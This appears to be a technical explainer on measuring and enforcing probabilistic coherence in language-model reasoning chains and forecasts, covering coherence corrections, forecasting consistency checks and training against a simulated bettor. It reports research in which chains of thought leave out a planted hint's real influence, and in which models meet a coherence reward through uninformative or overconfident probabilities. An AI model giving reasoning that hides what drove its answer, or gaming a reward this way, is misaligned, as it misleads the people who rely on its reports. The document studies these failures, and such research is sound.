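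The product of the step probabilities is useful for judging an answer only if the answer depends on those steps. Scalena and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b's solutions to hard math problems by slightly changing some of the numbers in the reasoning chain. In one condition, they changed numbers up to the jump in confidence and removed the rest of the chain. In the other, they changed numbers after the jump and kept the whole chain.

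| Share of numbers changed | Same answer after changes up to the jump | Same answer after changes past the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The steps up to the jump clearly matter. The later steps matter less, but the difference is smaller than the comparison suggests, because the model could still read the intact earlier steps when the researchers changed the later ones. Even then, changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers.

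Suppose a chain has 20 steps, each with a probability of 0.98 given that all earlier steps are right, and the answer depends only on the first eight. The product for all 20 steps is 0.67, but the product for the first eight is 0.85. A program that multiplies every score includes the other 12 steps, which lower the product without making the answer less likely to be right. Adams's probability logic avoids this error by giving unnecessary premises a weight of 0.

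If the model knows the answer before it starts writing, even the early steps may be unnecessary. Suppose it recalls the right answer 90% of the time and then writes a ten-step justification, where each step has a 0.95 probability of being correct if the earlier steps are correct. The probability that all ten steps are correct is about 0.60. If ten correct steps would prove the answer, 0.60 is a lower limit on the probability that the answer is right, but far below the actual 0.90. Finding an error in the justification would reduce the probability that the answer is right only to about 0.75.

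Boppana and colleagues found that stopping DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS 120B as soon as a probe was confident of the final answer saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU questions with similar accuracy, and up to 30% on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. The answer is therefore more likely to depend on the written steps when the question is hard. Matta and colleagues found that chain of thought made a small model more coherent on two-hop questions, which also suggests that some answers depend on what the model writes.

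The product can also be too high for the answer if the chain leaves out the real reason for that answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added to some questions a remark that a Stanford professor favored a randomly chosen option, then looked at cases where a model switched to that option. Some chains never acknowledged the remark's influence. In two of the distilled models, confidence in the professor's option still rose as these chains went on, so the written steps helped lead the model to it. In models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, confidence in the option was high from the beginning, even when the chain cited the professor.

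A chain can therefore influence the answer without revealing why the model chose it, or reveal why without having much influence. In the first case, every written claim may be true while the answer depends on an unwritten premise, that the professor's suggested answer is right. If the suggestion is picked at random from four options, that premise has a probability of 0.25. Multiplying the written steps' probabilities leaves the premise out, even if each probability is accurate.

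## Methods for making the probabilities agree

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to one step and 0.9 to the final answer, and the answer can't be right unless the step is. These numbers are incoherent, because the answer can't be more probable than something it requires. A program can correct the numbers afterward or prompt the model for them differently. Researchers can also train a model to give coherent numbers.

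### Moving to the nearest coherent numbers

The simplest correction replaces the stated probabilities with the coherent ones that minimize the sum of the squared changes. In this example, both probabilities become 0.8. The table shows the total squared error before and after the correction for each possible outcome.

| Outcome | Error with 0.7 and 0.9 | Error with 0.8 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Step right, answer right | 0.10 | 0.08 |
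| Step right, answer wrong | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Step wrong, answer wrong | 1.30 | 1.28 |

The total falls whatever happens, although the program knows nothing about whether the step or the answer is right.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. If a set is already coherent, no other set has an equal or lower total penalty in every outcome.

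For two events, the proof can be shown on a graph with the step's probability on one axis and the answer's on the other. The three possible outcomes are the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the coherent pairs fill the triangle between them. The point (0.7, 0.9) lies outside the triangle, and moving it to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three corners. The squared distance to a corner is the total error in that outcome, so the move reduces the total error whichever outcome occurs.

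The theorem holds for any continuous "proper" penalty, meaning one that people expect to minimize by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 0.6, and 0.2425 if they report 0.65. Absolute error isn't proper, because the same person can lower their expected error from 0.48 to 0.47 by reporting 0.65 instead of 0.6. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, replaced continuity with a weaker condition.

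Different penalties lead to different corrections. With a logarithmic penalty, the pair 0.7 and 0.9 becomes 0.82 and 0.82.

Rescaling probabilities so that they add up to 1 is common, but it doesn't have the same guarantee. The mechanic in the support theory example gave three exclusive causes probabilities of 0.67, 0.50 and 0.29. Rescaling turns these into 0.46, 0.34 and 0.20. If the cause is the battery, which the mechanic gave 0.67, rescaling raises the total squared error slightly, from 0.44 to 0.45. Subtracting 0.15 from each original number instead gives the nearest coherent set and lowers the error to 0.37.

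### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The program must be given the correct relationship between the events. In the pen problem, a faulty step can still lead to the right answer, so probabilities of 0.7 for the step and 0.9 for the answer are already coherent. If the step is wrong and the answer is right, changing both probabilities to 0.8 raises the total squared error from 0.50 to 0.68.

The guarantee also covers only the total error, so an accurate probability can get worse. Suppose answers given a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, but the step probability is inaccurate. Lowering the answer probability to 0.8 raises its expected squared error from 0.09 to 0.10. A weighted distance can keep the more reliable probability closer to its original value, but this requires knowing which one is more reliable. If changes to the answer probability count three times as much, both probabilities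 become 0.85.

When there are several steps, most of the correction may fall on their probabilities rather than the answer's. Suppose a model gives 0.95 to each of five steps, each considered by itself, and 0.60 to an answer that must be right if all five steps are. Given those step probabilities, the sum rule for doubts requires the answer's probability to be at least 0.75. The nearest coherent set splits the correction equally among the six numbers, so each step falls to 0.925 and the answer rises to only 0.625.

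Dragonevskiy tested this kind of correction on a small language model's answers to 206 pairs of linked questions. The share of correct answers rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that asked about the same claim in two ways.

That fall is consistent with the theorem, because the share of correct answers depends only on which side of 0.5 each probability is on. Suppose a true claim gets 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in another. Replacing both with their average, 0.45, lowers the total squared error from 0.625 to 0.605 but makes the one correct answer wrong.

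### Checking and correcting forecasts

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Daniel Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to models that forecast real events. The checks included negations, paraphrases, the law of total probability, and the product rule for two and three events. They took questions from forecasting websites and news articles, had a language model write the related questions, and asked each question separately.

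In one version of the Dutch-book measure, prices move as the bettor trades. This version gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. If an event and its negation have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, their total differs from 1 by 0.1, as it does for 0.89 and 0.01. But the bettor's guaranteed profit is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

For the product rule, a bet on "B given A" is canceled if A doesn't happen. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the first step of the pen problem, 0.80 to the second step given the first, and 0.85 to both steps together. The first two probabilities multiply to only 0.72. The best correction changes all three numbers, to 0.926, 0.856 and 0.792, and yields a profit of 0.026 in every outcome.

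Models that violated the two-event product rule more tended to forecast less accurately. Across the models tested, the size of the violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For violations of the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few models and that stronger models tend to be better at both coherence and forecasting. The correlation therefore doesn't show that making a model more coherent will make it more accurate.

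For each question, a program called ArbitrageForecaster writes related questions, gets forecasts for all of them, corrects the whole set so that their probabilities agree, and returns the corrected forecast for the original question. It can repeat the process, starting from the corrected forecasts. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini on news questions after four rounds. Lower numbers are better in every column.

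| Rule used for the correction | Negation violation | Product-rule violation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Law of total probability | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation nearly eliminated negation errors, but it doubled the violation of the product rule and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting with the law of total probability worked best, reducing violations on all ten checks and slightly improving the Brier score. However, Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy across the corrections.

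Accuracy can fall despite the theorem because the program keeps only one forecast from each corrected set. If a model forecasts less well when a question is negated, combining its forecasts for the original and negated questions can make the better one less accurate.

The corrected probabilities may not exactly satisfy even the rule used to correct them. Suppose a question gets a probability of 0.5, its paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. The program corrects the first to about 0.55 using the second, and the second to about 0.65 using the third, so the first two still disagree.

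Using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each extra round multiplies that number by 49. Paleka and colleagues estimated that, even with a cheap model, one round would cost about $0.02 per question and four rounds about $2,500.

### Changing the question

Asking about linked events together can remove much of the incoherence, as Andrews and Sarkar found with stock forecasts. Another method is to average several estimates of the same probability. Jhang (2026) compared single estimates with sets of five weighted estimates in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*.

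In one item, GPT-6.1 Sol was asked how likely it is that Tomasz, described as a keen birdwatcher, drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

Jhang ran 45 preregistered tests, not all of which compared the two formats. Eleven showed an effect in a clear direction, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum size Jhang had set in advance, and that effect was harmful. In that test, the prompt told gpt-oss-120b that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely the outcome was. Asking for five estimates increased the average error by 10.7 percentage points. A likely reason is that the correct answer was 100%, so any spread among the estimates pulled their average down. But the same change reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2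 points.

Using several estimates had no confirmed effect on how far models overrated conjunctions. Putting the related statements in one request helped a little, reducing the conjunction's probability relative to that of its less likely part by 2.3 to 3.4 points on average in four model setups.

In a later experiment on problems with calculable answers, asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 points. When Jhang averaged the same estimates with and without the weights, the errors differed by less than 0.1 point, so the harm came from asking for weights and not from the averaging.

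In a pilot with only four problems per condition, GPT-4o mini had the lowest average error, 6.4 points, when it broke the calculation into parts by first writing down a starting probability and how far the evidence should shift it. Its error was 10.9 points when it answered directly and 19.3 when it gave five estimates in any order. Giving five estimates did help Qwen3-8B, lowering its error from 29.9 to 18.3 points.

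These problems supply the numbers needed to calculate the answer. A model judging whether a step in its own reasoning is right usually has no such numbers, so decomposition may help less there.

### Training with logical rules

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, trained Llama 2 models to give answers that obey a supplied list of facts and rules. Before this training, the 70-billion-parameter model answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

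Their training penalty is called the semantic loss. For each rule, it adds up the probabilities of every combination of true and false that obeys the rule, then takes the negative logarithm:

loss = −log P(the rule holds)

For example, the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal" is broken only if a daffodil is a flower but not mortal. The method treats the model's answers about the two claims as independent. If the model assigns probability 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.6 to "a daffodil is mortal", the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.64. Training pushes this probability toward 1.

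A model can also satisfy the rule by assigning a low probability to the statement that a daffodil is a flower. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), an earlier version of the work, warns that training with the loss alone can therefore make a model less factual. To prevent this, the researchers add known facts to the rules. When few facts were available for training, models trained this way were more factual and consistent than models trained on the facts alone.

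The semantic loss penalizes coherent uncertainty, so it doesn't measure probabilistic coherence. Suppose a model gives a claim 0.7 and its negation 0.3. These add up to 1, but if the two answers are independent, the probability that exactly one of them is "true" is only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. At 0.9 and 0.1, this rises to 0.82, and it reaches 1 only when the model is certain. Rewarding certainty is reasonable for facts about daffodils, but for a reasoning step that really has a 70% chance of being right, the loss would reward overconfidence.

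The benefits also depend on how much the rules restrict the answer. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) applied the semantic loss to several prediction tasks, using rules written by language models. The average change in F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1, was at most 0.02 when those rules were equivalent to the intended ones. Gains were larger on heavily constrained tasks, reaching 0.11 to 0.15 on sudoku.

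### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy trained models with a direct penalty for incoherence. In the first training experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer factual questions while a simulated bettor looked for guaranteed profits. The bettor could exploit inconsistent probabilities for a claim and its negation, or different probabilities for the same claim in its Russian and English formats. The model's loss increased with the bettor's profit.

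On new claims, the median profit from negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 after training on the factual questions alone. But two of the four runs achieved this with probabilities that no longer reflected whether claims were true, and their accuracy on questions that required linking several facts fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of 0.5, and in the other it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

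The next experiment added a calibration term, which penalizes the squared error on claims whose truth is known. With this term, eight of ten runs stayed stable. A later experiment trained models with the calibration term but no bettor, which separates the effects of the two.

| | Factual questions only | With calibration term | With calibration term and bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit from negations | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
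| Average profit between formats | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The bettor accounted for all of the improvement between formats and much of the improvement on negations. Accuracy on new factual questions was 84.8% with both terms and 83.2% with neither, so improving coherence didn't reduce accuracy.

The calibration term may not be the only thing that prevented collapse. Unlike the first experiment, the second also saved the model every 200 training steps and kept the version with the best combination of accuracy and coherence. Its main runs also used a weaker betting penalty, although four runs with the original penalty did well too.

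Larger models needed different settings. With the smaller models' settings, one of four runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell to near-chance accuracy on facts. Weakening the bettor or strengthening the calibration term prevented this in four more runs. Dragonevskiy calls the experiments preregistered because dated files set out the criteria before each run, but no outside registry held them.

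The results on conjunctions matter most for chains of reasoning, and they are less encouraging. The bettor in the first experiment never exploited conjunctions, and the average profit available from them was 0.069 after training, almost the same as the untrained model's 0.070. Becoming coherent on negations evidently doesn't make a model follow the product rule.

### Coherent but uninformative

Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their Dutch-book measure as a training reward, because a program can calculate it exactly. But they point out that a forecaster who is certain of one outcome is perfectly coherent. A model trained only on this reward could therefore get the full reward without learning anything about the events.

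The table compares four artificial forecasters on a set of claims and their negations, half of which are true. The last forecaster gives each claim a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 and is on the correct side of 0.5 nine times out of ten. Informativeness is Dragonevskiy's measure of how far a probability is from 0.5. It ranges from 0 at a probability of 0.5 to 1 at a probability of 0 or 1.

| Forecaster | Passes negation | Passes product rule | Brier score | Informativeness |
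|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everything 0.5 | Yes | No | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gives everything 1 | No | Yes | 0.50 | 1 |
| Picks a consistent set of 0s and 1s at random | Yes | Yes | 0.50 | 1 |
| Coherent and usually right | Yes | Yes | 0.09 | 0.53 |

Combining checks catches the first two forecasters. The one that always answers 0.5 fails the product rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, and the one that gives everything 1 fails the negation check. No coherence check can catch the third, since its answers describe a possible world, or a forecaster that treats every unrelated claim as a separate coin toss and gives each pair 0.25. Detecting these two requires comparing the probabilities with the truth, for example by computing the Brier score or measuring how well they separate true claims from false ones.

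Informativeness can signal overconfidence without an answer key if some claims are unknowable, because an honest model should be much less certain about invented people and places than about real ones. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, passed this test, with informativeness 0.34 to 0.48 higher on real content than on fictional content. The untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an informativeness near 1 almost everywhere, so saturation at least partly explains its near-zero median profit.

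Checking whether step probabilities are calibrated requires grading the steps as well as the answers. Suppose a model gives each of ten steps a probability of 0.99, given that the earlier steps are right, and gives the answer 0.91. The step probabilities multiply to 0.904, so they are coherent with the answer's. If 91% of such answers are right, the probabilities also look well calibrated to someone who grades only the answers. But if the model often recalls the answer instead of deriving it, all ten steps might be right only 60% of the time.
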